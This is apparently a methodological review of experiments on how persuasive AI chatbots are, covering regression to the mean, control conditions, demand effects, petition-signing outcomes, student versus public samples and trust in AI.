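| Assumed retest correlation | Rise from 3.19 with no persuasion | Fall from 7.49 with no persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
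| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 1.12 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 1.40 | 0.75 |
| *Observed right after* | *1.25* | *0.39* |
| *Observed after two weeks* | *1.48* | *0.53* |

Over five minutes the correlation is probably very high, because people remember the number they chose. Over two weeks it will be lower, and a value of about 0.5 to 0.65 would produce most or all of the two-week shifts without any persuasion. Such a value is plausible for a single rating that participants had 13 seconds to give. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave the same people sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save others, on two occasions. Some participants made a judgement the first time but not the second. The researchers wondered whether such dilemmas are unusually hard, but their summary for Imperfect Cognitions, *How stable are moral judgments* (2022), reports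 similar retest correlations for other moral questions.

The control average in the main results can't rule out regression to the mean. It combines low ratings, which tend to rise, with high ratings, which tend to fall, so it would stay near 5.4 even if both were regressing strongly. The persuasion index has the same weakness. In the persuasive rounds it counts any movement towards the middle as a success, but in the unrelated chats it counts rises as positive and falls as negative wherever the person started. It also gives more weight to changes from low ratings, since a move from 3 to 4 counts as 33% and a move from 7 to 6 as 14%.

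### What the supplement shows

Teng and colleagues knew about the problem, and their supplement describes an analysis meant to rule it out. They rightly split the control ratings by whether they began above or below 5, and compared each group with the persuasive rounds that started on the same side.

From just before to just after the conversation, the control ratings did not change significantly for either strictness or leniency, while the ratings in the persuasive rounds did. The difference between the control and persuasive rounds was significant for strictness (p = 0.008, 23 people) and for leniency (p = 0.045, 49 people). Regression to the mean therefore doesn't explain the immediate shifts, though the leniency result is only just significant.

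For the two-week claim, the team changed the comparison, leaving out the first rating and measuring change only from just after the conversation to the follow-up. In that period the high control ratings fell significantly (p = 0.005), while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed where they were. The team concluded that persuasion had lasted. But the fall in the control ratings narrowed the gap between the groups, so the significant difference the team found (p = 0.033) is evidence that the control ratings were moving toward those the chatbot had lowered. The low control ratings also rose a little, though not significantly.

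To show a lasting effect, the team would have to compare the change from first to last rating in the persuasive rounds with the change in the matching control ratings, and the paper doesn't report that test. The persuaded ratings may still have moved further overall, but the supplement doesn't establish it. The abstract's claim that the effect grew over the two weeks has even less support, because the ratings right after the conversation and at follow-up did not differ significantly in either direction.

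Researchers can avoid most of this when they design the study. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects*, a paper on trials of pain treatments, suggests taking several measurements before treatment, or grouping patients by their starting score before randomising them. In a chatbot study, participants could rate each scenario twice beforehand. The first rating would decide which way the chatbot argues, and the second would be the baseline for measuring change. Software could instead pick the direction at random, so that regression would increase the chatbot's measured effect about as often as it reduced it.

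The paper lists two main limitations: it covers only moral judgements, and the follow-up lasted only two weeks. It doesn't mention the student pool, although the title refers to "human moral values" and the discussion moves on to billions of users.

### Choosing the control condition

Even with matched starting points, the Hong Kong comparison mixes the effect of one-sided argument with the effect of reflection. In the persuasive rounds, participants spent five minutes discussing the misconduct with a chatbot that asked for their reasons and brought up points they might have missed. In the control rounds, they talked about pets. A participant might become more lenient simply from thinking about why the manager did it, without being steered. The team could have separated the two effects by adding rounds in which the chatbot discussed the misconduct without taking a side.

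What a treatment effect measures depends on the control condition.

| Control condition | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| No conversation | Using a chatbot, thinking about the issue and hearing one side |
| Conversation on an unrelated subject | Thinking about the issue and hearing one side |
| Balanced conversation on the same issue | Hearing one side |
| Written message making the same case | Having a conversation instead of reading |
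| Same persuasive chatbot without one feature | That feature |

The best comparison depends on the purpose. A regulator who wants to know how a campaign's chatbot would affect people who wouldn't otherwise have thought about the issue needs to compare it with an unrelated conversation or no conversation. A researcher who wants to know why the chatbot works needs a closer comparison. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* describes a very close one. Its 1,500 participants all talked with the same persuasive chatbot, and only the notice on the survey page differed. The server never received participants' group assignments, so the chatbot could not have behaved differently depending on the group.

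### A chatbot with access to heart rate and pupil size

*Sensed but Not Told* is an experiment by a team at Adelaide University on whether a chatbot becomes more persuasive if it receives signals from a person's body. The team recruited 24 participants, aged 18 to 40, through university channels. Each participant rated 20 statements on subjects such as AI ethics and the cost of living, and picked four on which they had a clear position. Wearing a virtual-reality headset, they then had four spoken conversations in which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, argued the opposite side.

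The headset recorded heart rate and pupil size throughout. In two of the four conversations, but not the others, the software gave the chatbot a summary of how much these had varied while the participant listened and replied. Halfway through the session, the experimenter told participants that the chatbot would now read their signals.

In the two conversations before that announcement, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with the signals and 2.33 without them, a difference of 1.42 points (interval 0.66 to 2.17). The standardised effect passes the check that the Hong Kong figures failed, because 3.87 ÷ √24 gives the printed value of 0.79. Across all four conversations, participants' opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's side with the signals than without them (interval 0.06 to 1.07).

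The study needed a laboratory because the two conditions had to look and feel the same. The sensors are built into the headset, so participants wore identical equipment whether or not the data reached the chatbot. Online volunteers rarely own such a headset, and asking them to attach a heart monitor for only some conversations would have revealed which conversations used the data. In an interview afterwards, one participant said they knew the chatbot was using the signals but couldn't tell how.

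When the chatbot received the signals, it also had instructions to infer the participant's state, choose a tone and adapt its argument. Without the signals, it didn't have those instructions either. In an earlier test, four researchers who didn't know the condition judged whether replies had been adapted to emotion. They saw adaptation in 99.6% of cases when the chatbot had both data and instructions, 15.1% with instructions alone and 2.8% with data alone. So the combination changed the replies, but the main experiment can't separate the effect of the signals from that of the instructions, and nothing shows that the chatbot read anyone's emotions correctly. A control chatbot with the same instructions and another person's heart rate would have tested whether the participant's own signals mattered.

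The conversations also differed in style. With the signals, 68% of the chatbot's replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% without them. Conversations with the signals were also slightly shorter. Perhaps a chatbot that makes statements seems more persuasive than one that keeps asking questions. If so, a researcher could get the same result by telling the chatbot to ask fewer questions.

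The study had no neutral conversation, so it measures what the signals and instructions added, not how persuasive the chatbot was. Of the 93 conversations in which the participant didn't start at the midpoint, 37 ended with movement towards the chatbot's side and 12 with movement away. Not all of that should be credited to persuasion, because participants had picked statements on which they held clear positions and the chatbot took the opposite side, so regression to the mean would also move their ratings towards the chatbot's side. The comparison with and without signals is much safer, because the same people chose their topics in the same way for both.

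Opinions moved towards the chatbot in 53% of conversations with the signals and 26% of those without, so movement was about twice as common with the signals. The paper also reports this as 3.2 times the odds. That figure is higher because odds are the number of conversations with movement divided by the number without movement.

### Feeling persuaded and changing one's mind

The Adelaide team's main outcome was perceived persuasiveness, which is how persuasive participants rated the chatbot. This is different from attitude change. One participant said in an interview that the chatbot's points were "quite valid" but had no effect because the participant already held a strong opinion. Someone's view can also drift without their finding the chatbot impressive.

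After the announcement about the signals, the gap in perceived persuasiveness shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33. The team found no clear change in how the signals affected attitudes, but a study with 24 people could easily miss one. The 0.57-point estimate combines conversations from before and after the announcement, so it doesn't isolate the effect of hidden signals. And because the announcement always came halfway through, tiredness or practice could have narrowed the gap in ratings. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to tell only some participants, chosen at random, about the signals.

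*The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis of 40 results, found a moderate correlation of 0.41 between how effective people considered a message and their attitudes. This doesn't show that the chatbot with the higher rating changes more minds. Suppose chatbot A's users rate it 5 out of 7 on average and their attitudes shift by 4 points, while chatbot B's users rate it 4 and shift by 8. Ratings and attitude change could still be positively correlated among each chatbot's users, but someone choosing by average rating would pick A, the less persuasive chatbot.

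In the Hong Kong study, participants rated the persuasive and the unrelated chatbot about equally convincing, even though only the persuasive one changed their moral ratings. Teng and colleagues took the similar scores to mean that participants hadn't noticed the attempt to influence them, but a person can notice that a chatbot is pushing a view and still find it as convincing as an unrelated one. The lack of a significant difference in 53 people's ratings also doesn't show that the ratings were equal.

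Researchers can ask participants directly whether they recognised that someone had tried to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports such a measure. It also uses a better test of whether two conditions are equally persuasive. The researchers decided in advance that a difference under 3.7 points on a 100-point scale would be too small to matter, then showed that labelling the chatbot as AI changed persuasion by less than that.

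### Giving the answer the researchers want

Participants may also move their ratings because they think they are supposed to, which researchers call a demand effect. The Hong Kong design makes this more likely, because participants rated, discussed and rated again several times with the misconduct as the subject and several times with a harmless one. An attentive student could work out which ratings the researchers expected to change. The control rounds wouldn't cancel this out, because participants would have no reason to think a chat about pets should change a moral rating.

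To measure demand effects, researchers tell some participants what the study is supposed to find and see whether their answers shift. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 such results from 52 studies. On average, answers shifted towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations (interval 0.12 to 0.31). That is about 5 points on a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25. Given the spread of single ratings in the Hong Kong pilot, it would be about half a point, slightly more than the immediate leniency shift. The results varied so much that the expected range for a new study was −0.46 to 0.89, so in some settings answers shift away from the hypothesis.

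Other evidence suggests smaller effects. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, estimated bounds averaging 0.13 standard deviations across 11 standard tasks. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five political science experiments with over 12,000 participants. Telling people the hypothesis didn't change the results, and there was no consistent effect even when people were paid to confirm it. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025), with 2,254 participants, is closer to the Hong Kong study because it included a moral dilemma. Participants who were told the hypothesis understood it, but their judgements stayed the same.

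Most of this work was done online, and results may differ in a campus laboratory. Mummolo and Peterson point out that demand effects in laboratories come mainly from subtle cues that researchers give when they meet participants, which an automated survey removes. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) tested 236 undergraduates from a university's laboratory pool. They told some students that choosing a higher or lower amount than usual would do the researchers a favour, and the students hardly responded. That is reassuring about students, but less so about laboratories, because the sessions took place over the internet. The tasks also involved real money, so pleasing the researchers could cost students money, which is not true of changing a moral rating from 7 to 6.

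In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review the evidence and conclude that demand effects probably have limited impact and that good design is usually enough to address them. The Hong Kong team took the sensible precaution of using an experimenter who didn't understand Chinese, the language of the conversations, and who made this clear, so participants could speak without worrying about being judged.

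Persuasion experiments also provide some evidence. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, opinions moved by 13.1 points when participants knew only that they were talking to an AI, and by 6.3 when they also read that it had instructions to persuade them. If participants had simply been eager to go along with the chatbot, telling them its aim should have increased the movement. The comparison isn't conclusive, because participants learned the chatbot's aim, not the researchers' hypothesis, and some may have thought they were supposed to resist after reading such a warning.

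On this evidence, demand effects seem unlikely to explain all of an 8- to 14-point shift in a large online study, but they could plausibly explain a good part of a shift of less than half a point among students in a laboratory. Researchers can check for these effects by asking participants at the end what they thought the study was about, or by telling a random half of them the hypothesis.

### Attitudes and action

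Another way to deal with polite answers is to record an action that takes more effort than a click. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* describes two experiments, with samples of 8,000 and 9,950, in which chatbots tried to get UK adults to sign real petitions on issues such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation. Control participants talked with a chatbot about a neutral subject such as recycling.

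Persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the second, support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 standard deviations, so measuring only attitudes would have made the chatbots look fairly weak. Attitudes changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signing increased mostly among people who already supported it and could sign without changing their opinion.

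The researchers also tested whether the chatbots that changed attitudes most produced the most signatures. The correlation between attitude change and signing was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. In the second experiment, focusing on facts about the issue was the best strategy for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

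This is weaker evidence than the number of participants suggests, because the two correlations are based on only 15 and eight points. Their 95% intervals run from about −0.5 to 0.5 and from −0.6 to 0.8, respectively, so a fairly strong link remains possible. The eight strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, which makes any link harder to detect. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021), which compared 22 variations in messages across 317 studies, found that whichever version did better on attitudes generally did better on intentions and behaviour. Perhaps conversations in which a chatbot asks for an immediate signature work differently from the messages in those studies. For now, attitude change seems a reasonable sign that a chatbot has some influence, but an unreliable way to predict how much people will do.

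Neither the Hong Kong nor the Adelaide team recorded any action. Both could have, for instance by letting participants donate part of their payment to a relevant charity. But a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone signs a petition, provides little information per person. If about half of participants would sign, a study with separate groups would need around 100 people per group to detect the larger petition effect reliably, and about 240 per group to detect the smaller one.

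### What the two small studies establish

The Hong Kong study gives good evidence that five minutes with a chatbot can make young adults at one university rate misconduct as more wrong. The evidence that it can make them more lenient is weaker. Participants gave these ratings straight after the conversation, and part of the change may come from thinking about the case or guessing what the researchers wanted. Punishment ratings, which the chatbot was not instructed to change, changed less consistently. It is not yet known whether any of the effects lasted two weeks, but the team could test this with ratings it already has.

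The Adelaide study shows that a chatbot can seem considerably more persuasive to the people it talks to when it is given hidden body signals and instructions to use them. The evidence on attitudes is weaker, since the interval starts at 0.06 points. The team names the small university sample as a limitation, but it is enough to show that the effect can occur. Repeating the study with false signals would help explain the effect more than recruiting a larger or more varied group of participants.

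## Whether students can stand in for the public

The Hong Kong and Adelaide teams both recruited their participants through a university. Psychologists debated this practice long before chatbots, and most of their arguments also apply to AI persuasion.

### The case against students

The best-known critic is the psychologist David Sears, who complained in 1986 that social psychology relied too narrowly on college sophomores. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Random is That?* quotes his view that students are likely to have less settled attitudes, a less settled sense of who they are, stronger cognitive skills and less stable friendships than other people, and to comply more readily with authority.

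Several of these differences could affect a persuasion experiment. A student who has never thought about road charges has no firm view for a chatbot to overcome. One who is used to doing what lecturers ask may move the slider because the experimenter seems to want it. Both would make the chatbot look more persuasive than it would be with the public. Stronger cognitive skills could have the opposite effect if students are quicker to spot a weak argument. Sears thought students were easier to persuade overall, but his argument was conceptual and he had no data showing that student samples had misled researchers.

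The complaint had little effect on practice. In 1999, students still made up 86% of the samples in one leading social psychology journal and 63% in another.

A broader objection is that students come from an unusual part of humanity. Lumen Learning's textbook chapter *A Caution* uses the label WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), which Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan popularised in 2010. How much this matters depends on the target population. A study of American students is a poor basis for claims about people in general, but so is a study of 40,000 American adults. If the target is the American public, only the differences between students and other Americans matter.

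### Why a difference in traits may not matter

*Students as Experimental Participants* (Druckman and Kam, 2009) defends student samples by arguing that a trait such as having unsettled attitudes distorts the result only if students differ from the public on that trait and the treatment effect also depends on it. If either condition fails, the estimate from a student sample is correct on average.

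They illustrated this with simulated experiments on 200 people, half of whom received a persuasive message. Each person had a score from 0 to 1 for how settled their attitudes were. In the student sample, 90% scored 0 and 10% scored 1. Scores in the general public centred on 0.5. In a third sample, of people attending a political convention, 10% scored 0 and 90% scored 1.

In one version, the message moved everyone by 4 points. In the other, it moved people by 5 points minus 5 times their score for how settled their attitudes were, so people with completely settled attitudes (a score of 1) did not move.

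| Sample | Average score | Estimate if the effect is constant | Estimate if the effect varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.1 | 4 | 4.5 |
| General public | 0.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Convention-goers | 0.9 | 4 | 0.5 |

In the version where the effect varies with the score, the student estimate is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5 points, nearly twice the effect on the public, which is 2.5 points. The 2-point error equals the gap between the two samples' average scores (0.4) multiplied by the change in the effect per unit of score (5 points).

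The same calculation can be used to estimate the error from any trait that differs between students and the public, as long as the effect changes steadily with that trait. Suppose a chatbot's effect shrinks by 1 point for each decade of age, and the participants are 21 on average while the public is 48. A student study would then overstate the effect by 2.7 points. If the effect shrinks by only a tenth of a point per decade, the study would overstate it by just 0.27 points.

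The trait that matters may be less obvious than age, such as whether people have already heard the argument. Druckman and Kam describe a survey experiment about a publicly owned casino, run while the casino was under political debate. Reading about its economic benefits did not change the opinions of people who followed the news closely, probably because they already knew the argument. A chatbot's best argument for road charges might likewise be new to students but familiar to commuters who have argued about them for years.

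Druckman and Kam advise researchers who suspect that a trait matters to measure it and estimate how the effect changes with it. In the simulations, this method recovered the true relationship on average from all three samples, even though only 20 of the 200 students had settled attitudes.

But a single study of that size would rarely come close. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the estimated difference between settled and unsettled students would have a standard error of about 12 points, or 7 if the analysis also used earlier ratings that correlate at 0.8 with the final ones. Detecting the true difference of only 5 points with 80% power would take about 3,100 students, even with the earlier ratings. Druckman and Kam acknowledge that an estimate that is right on average helps little when its uncertainty is large. They treat this as a routine problem of data analysis, but it makes their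 remedy useless for a study with 50 participants. Researchers also have to guess which trait matters before they can measure it.

Druckman and Kam conclude that critics of a student sample should have to show that it is a problem. That seems fair when the claim is only that a chatbot can persuade people. It seems less fair when researchers present an estimate from students as the size of the effect on the public, because critics can't tell from the students' results how older or less educated people would respond.

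### Levels, direction and size

People who compare students with the public may be asking whether the two groups start with similar opinions, whether a treatment shifts their opinions in the same direction, or whether it shifts them by the same amount. Evidence on one of these questions is often quoted as if it were evidence on another.

Suppose students who talk to the neutral chatbot rate the road charge at 60 on average, while members of the public rate it at 45. If the persuasive chatbot raises both averages by 8 points, the levels differ but the effect is the same. If it raises the student average by 8 and the public's by 3, the effects differ in size but have the same direction. If it raises the student average by 8 but lowers the public's by 2, perhaps because older drivers resent being lectured, the effects have opposite directions.

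Student samples are least reliable for estimating the level of an opinion among the public, such as national support for road charges. Basil, in *Student Samples in Research*, warns that studies which use students to describe the overall population are likely to be problematic. However, a persuasion experiment doesn't need to get the level right, because it measures the difference between two groups' averages.

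Students resemble the public more than many critics assume. Druckman and Kam compared college students with other Americans in a 2006 survey of 2,232 people. They found no significant difference in average party loyalty, ideology, trust in others, views on immigrants or how closely people followed politics. Students did differ in religious attendance and political knowledge, and they used the internet more for news and watched less network television news. The study compared only averages, and the survey predates chatbots by many years.

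A difference in levels between students and other groups can also mislead critics of student samples. Druckman and Kam discuss an experiment in which students and military officers made different decisions about counterterrorism and used different information to reach them. The experimenters concluded that student samples are often inappropriate. Druckman and Kam thought this premature because the experiment had not shown why the groups differed. If expertise explained the difference, for instance, a study that measured it might have found the same pattern among students alone.

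### Comparisons that included students

*On the Use of College Students in Social Science Research* (2001), by the business professor Robert Peterson, drew on 30 meta-analyses that reported results separately for students and other adults. They covered more than 350,000 people and 65 relationships between behavioural or psychological variables. The Association for Psychological Science reports that nearly one in five relationships went in opposite directions in the two groups. In another 29%, the larger effect was at least twice the smaller.

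Peterson's meta-analysis is the strongest evidence against relying on students, but it probably exaggerates the problem. Even two samples from the same population can give estimates with opposite signs if the true effect is small. This happens 19% of the time when the true effect is 1.25 standard errors in each sample. The relationships Peterson examined were each based on more than 5,000 people on average, so chance alone is unlikely to explain all the reversals. But the studies of students may also have used different tasks, measures and settings from the studies of other adults, so some of the differences Peterson found may have little to do with who took part.

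Peterson found no systematic pattern in the differences between students and other adults, so researchers can't correct student results with a fixed adjustment, such as reducing every estimate by a fifth. He also found that students' answers varied slightly less than other adults' answers, so the same shift in points produces a slightly larger standardised effect among students.

A fairer test gives the same experiment to both groups at about the same time. Mullinix, Leeper and colleagues (2015), in *The Generalizability of Survey Experiments*, did this in late 2012 with five samples:

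- a nationally representative online sample of Americans
- undergraduates, who took part in person for course credit
- university staff
- voters leaving polling places
- workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do small tasks for pay

Everyone took part in three experiments on framing, which means presenting an issue to emphasise one consideration. In one, some participants read only how much student debt Americans owed, while others read that repaying a loan is a personal responsibility. All then rated a proposal to forgive the debt. The other two experiments were about a rally by a hate group and a bill on immigration.

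In all three experiments, the effects among undergraduates had the same direction as those in the national sample and were similar in size, even on student debt, where students might have been expected to resist the argument. The staff and MTurk results also matched the national sample's. The voters' results differed in two of the three experiments. In the rally experiment, voters were already very tolerant without the argument about free speech, so their tolerance had little room to rise. Mullinix and colleagues suggest that having just voted may have made them more tolerant, in which case the timing of the experiment mattered more than the kind of people who took part.

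These results are encouraging, but three experiments on one kind of message are a small sample. Even where the student and national estimates don't differ significantly, the true difference may still be fairly large. The undergraduates also sat at laptops on campus while the national sample answered online, so an effect of the setting could have hidden a difference between students and the public.

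### Comparisons that involved only online workers

Defenders of student samples often cite two larger comparisons, although neither included a student pool. The first is in the second part of the same paper, where Mullinix and colleagues used MTurk to repeat 20 experiments that other researchers had run on national samples, on topics ranging from mortgage foreclosures to smallpox vaccination. Of 36 treatment effects, 29 led to the same conclusion in both samples, and none was significant in opposite directions.

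The 29 matches include cases in which neither sample produced a significant effect, which can happen just because both samples were too small to detect one. Comparing effect sizes is more informative. The two samples gave significantly different effects for the first treatment in four of the 20 experiments, and for the second treatment in none of the 16 experiments that had one.

Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, extended this work to 27 experiments and again found that MTurk results corresponded closely to national ones. They argue that the results match because the effects in such experiments vary little from person to person. In most cases, the effects were also similar across subgroups, such as younger and older participants. This is the constant effect in Druckman and Kam's simulation, and if it held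 for chatbots, a student sample would measure persuasion as well as any other.

The paper's analyses used 69,599 observations, though it is often cited as covering 101,745 responses. *Errata*, a 2026 list of corrections, explains that the larger number counts everyone in the surveys that carried the experiments, sometimes more than once. The estimates are unaffected.

The total number of observations is still large, but it comes to only about 1,300 per sample. A two-group study of that size has 80% power to detect a difference in effects between two equal subgroups only if the difference is at least about 0.3 standard deviations, or 8 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 25. Many average effects are smaller than that. The 27 pairs together are much more informative than any single pair, but they can't rule out moderate differences in a particular experiment.

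Gelman responded to the paper in *Treatment interactions can be hard to estimate from data* (2019). He objected to the idea that variation in treatment effects is rare, arguing that all effects vary and the useful question is how much. He also thought the amount of variation might depend on what researchers study. In most of these experiments, everyone in a group read the same short text. A chatbot adapts its argument to each person, which might reduce differences in effect between people if it finds the right argument for everyone, or increase them if some people give it more information to use. Survey experiments with fixed texts can't show which of these happens.

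### An AI adviser tested on students and older adults

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn to distrust a chatbot that keeps giving them wrong answers. They ran similar experiments with students and older adults.

In the first experiment, 123 psychology undergraduates with a mean age of 21.6 answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability and rated their confidence. Then they discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, for up to five minutes each. The software set which answer the chatbot argued for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. After each conversation, participants learned which answer was right. In the fifth conversation, the chatbot always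 disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

Students switched to the chatbot's answer 95% of the time if it had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time and 61% if it had always been wrong. They adjusted their trust to its record, but most still followed a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row.

The second experiment repeated this with 128 undergraduates who were never told the right answers. The chatbot's record now made no difference, and the three figures were 90%, 88% and 89%.

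For the third experiment, the team recruited 420 undergraduates and chose at random which of them would learn the right answers. The last conversation was now about a question that the student had answered correctly and was very sure of. Among students who learned the right answers, 67% gave in to a chatbot that had always been right and 21% to one that had always been wrong. Among those who did not, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Other students received only a one-line hint with the chatbot's answer, which persuaded far fewer of them.

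For the fourth experiment, the team switched to Prolific because pairing some participants with human advisers required many people to be online at once. The experiment included 386 American adults with a mean age of 36.8. Of these, 123 acted as advisers, 123 received advice from them and 140 received advice from GPT-5. Everyone who received advice also learned the right answers, and advisers had been right either always or half the time.

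| | Students, first experiment | Online adults, fourth experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People advised by a chatbot | 123 | 140 |
| Chatbot | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 |
| Average confidence before the last conversation | 21% | 90% |
| Switched if the chatbot had always been right | 95% | 90% |
| Switched if it had been right half the time | 80% | 55% |
| Switched if it had always been wrong | 61% | Not tested |

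A better record made the chatbot more persuasive in both pools. The gap was 15 percentage points among students and 35 among the older adults, but this doesn't mean that older people learn faster. The students discussed the questions they were least sure about, and Jones and colleagues calculated that about 40% would have switched by chance alone. With 95% switching in one student group, there was also little room for a larger gap. On the log-odds scale that the team used for its tests, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, the effects are much closer, at 1.71 for students and 2.13 for older adults. The student figure was not statistically significant on its own, although a related measure based on confidence was.

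Students and online adults are more comparable in the first conversation, before the chatbot had any record, when both groups were about 90% sure of their answers. Among participants whose chatbot would be right half the time and who disagreed with it in that conversation, 77% of students and 74% of online adults switched. The similarity is reassuring, but the figures come from only about 20 students and 40 adults, so the true gap could be 20 points in either direction. The chatbots and some of the questions also differed between the groups.

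The results also count against the idea that the effects were large because undergraduates are impressionable. Jones and colleagues measured shifts in confidence of up to 48 points in the first experiment, compared with 5 to 15 points in typical persuasion studies, but the older adults shifted by 82 points after advice from a chatbot that had always been right. They moved further mainly because they started out more certain, so switching sides took them across more of the scale. The chatbot also always disagreed in the final conversation, which left participants in both pools plenty of room to move.

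The team never ran the condition without feedback on the online adults. The most worrying finding, that people keep trusting a chatbot that is always wrong if nobody corrects it, therefore comes entirely from undergraduates at one American university. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The finding may well hold for older adults, since someone who can't check an answer has the same difficulty at any age, but these experiments don't show how large the effect would be for them. The student evidence is also imprecise. In the third experiment, the 10-point difference without feedback has an interval of roughly 20 points either side, so a good record might still have helped the chatbot a little.

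The team compared the chatbot with human advisers only on Prolific. Across all conversations, participants ended up with the chatbot's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65%.

### Age, education and willingness to think

Students differ from the public most obviously in age and education, and student pools are badly suited to studying either. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, participants' ages had a standard deviation of 2.3 years, compared with 14.2 in the fourth. Estimating how persuasion changes with age to the same precision would take about 38 times as many students as online adults. Even then, researchers would have to assume that a trend between 19 and 25 continues to 70. Education is even harder to study this way, because a pool of current undergraduates includes nobody who left school at 16, however many are recruited.

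Studies of adults provide better evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 sample was unrepresentative, but weighting it by age, sex and education barely changed the main results. If chatbots persuaded some of these groups much more than others, the weighting would probably have changed the results noticeably, though it might not have revealed small differences. People who sign up for online studies may also differ from others of the same age and education, which this weighting would not correct.

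Other traits may matter more than either. In their three student experiments, Jones and colleagues found that people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, were harder to persuade. For each standard deviation higher that participants scored on this trait, the chatbot's success rate was 3.9 percentage points lower. Participants who said they knew more about physics, logic or probability were no better at resisting persuasion.

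The evidence suggests that students score only slightly higher than the public on need for cognition. Druckman and Kam report that students in an earlier study by Kam averaged 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.60 in a national survey from 2000. That gap is between a tenth and a quarter of a standard deviation, depending on which sample's spread is used. Multiplied by 3.9, it would make students less than 1 percentage point harder to persuade. This estimate is rough because the two studies measured the trait with different questions and Kam's students may not resemble today's.

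A direct test would give students and other adults the same chatbot, prompt and issues in the same weeks. Detecting a 5-point difference between the effects on the two groups would take about 570 people in each group, if ratings before and after correlate at 0.8. With 200 in each, the interval around the difference would extend about 6 points either way, which is narrow enough to rule out the possibility that a chatbot moves students by 12 points and the public by none. At least some of the students should take part online, because if they all came to a laboratory while the other adults took part at home, a difference could come from either the people or the place.

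## Whether familiarity with generative AI changes the result

A common worry about student samples is that students use chatbots more than other people do. A student study will underestimate a chatbot's effect on the public if experience makes people harder to persuade, and overestimate it if experience makes them easier to persuade. Some evidence supports each possibility, partly because "experience" covers several different things.

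### How much experience participants have

Participants in the Hong Kong study had used generative AI for just over two years on average, longer than anyone in 2023 had used ChatGPT.

Adults older than typical students who take part in online studies can be heavy users too. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) recruited 407 UK adults through Prolific, with an average age of 41. Chatbots were used daily by 45%, weekly by 35% and monthly or less by 18%, while 2% had never used one. These figures don't show how far students differ from the public, because the Hong Kong team reported how long people had used AI, not how often, and people who sign up for online studies may use it more than other adults. But they suggest that a student sample isn't necessarily more experienced than an online one.

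Any gap between students and the public also changes as chatbots spread. If a chatbot moves regular users 5 points less than everyone else, the error in a student estimate is 5 points multiplied by the difference between the shares of students and the public who use chatbots regularly, as in Druckman and Kam's simulations. The usage figures in this table are invented.

| | Students who are regular users | Public who are regular users | Gap | Student estimate too low by |
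|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early on | 60% | 20% | 40 percentage points | 2 points |
| Three years later | 95% | 75% | 20 percentage points | 1 point |

In this example, the early students (60%) are closer to the later public (75%) than the later students (95%) are. In terms of experience, then, an old student study isn't always a worse guide to today's public, though the chatbot it tested will be out of date. Readers need to know when researchers collected the data as well as who took part.

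### Four kinds of familiarity

Someone can use ChatGPT every day without knowing how it works, or understand it well and distrust it. Researchers therefore have to measure use, understanding and trust separately.

| Kind of familiarity | Example of a question | How it might affect persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of use | How often do you use a chatbot? | Habit may make people trusting, or practice may make them better at arguing back. Newcomers may be more impressed. |
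| Technical knowledge | How does a chatbot choose its next word? | People who know how chatbots produce answers may be more sceptical of them. |
| Trust | Do you generally trust tools like ChatGPT? | People who trust chatbots may accept more of what they say. |
| Beliefs about chatbots | Could you change a chatbot's mind? | The effect depends on the belief. |

### Trust and frequency of use

The most consistent finding is that chatbots are more persuasive to people who already trust AI. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory talked with GPT-4 Turbo. The chatbot argued against the theory with some of them and discussed an unrelated subject with the rest. Compared with the unrelated conversations, the arguments lowered belief by 16.8 points in the first experiment and 12.3 in the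 second.

The team tested whether this effect depended on familiarity with generative AI, use of it, trust in it, or traits such as age and education. Of these, only trust in AI and trust in institutions consistently made a difference.

*Just the Facts* later pooled both experiments with a newer one, for a total of 2,594 people who had all answered the same question about trust before the conversation. For each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale, the treatment effect was 2.1 points larger (interval 1.1 to 3.2). People whose trust was one standard deviation below average moved less than more trusting people, but still by 10.7 points.

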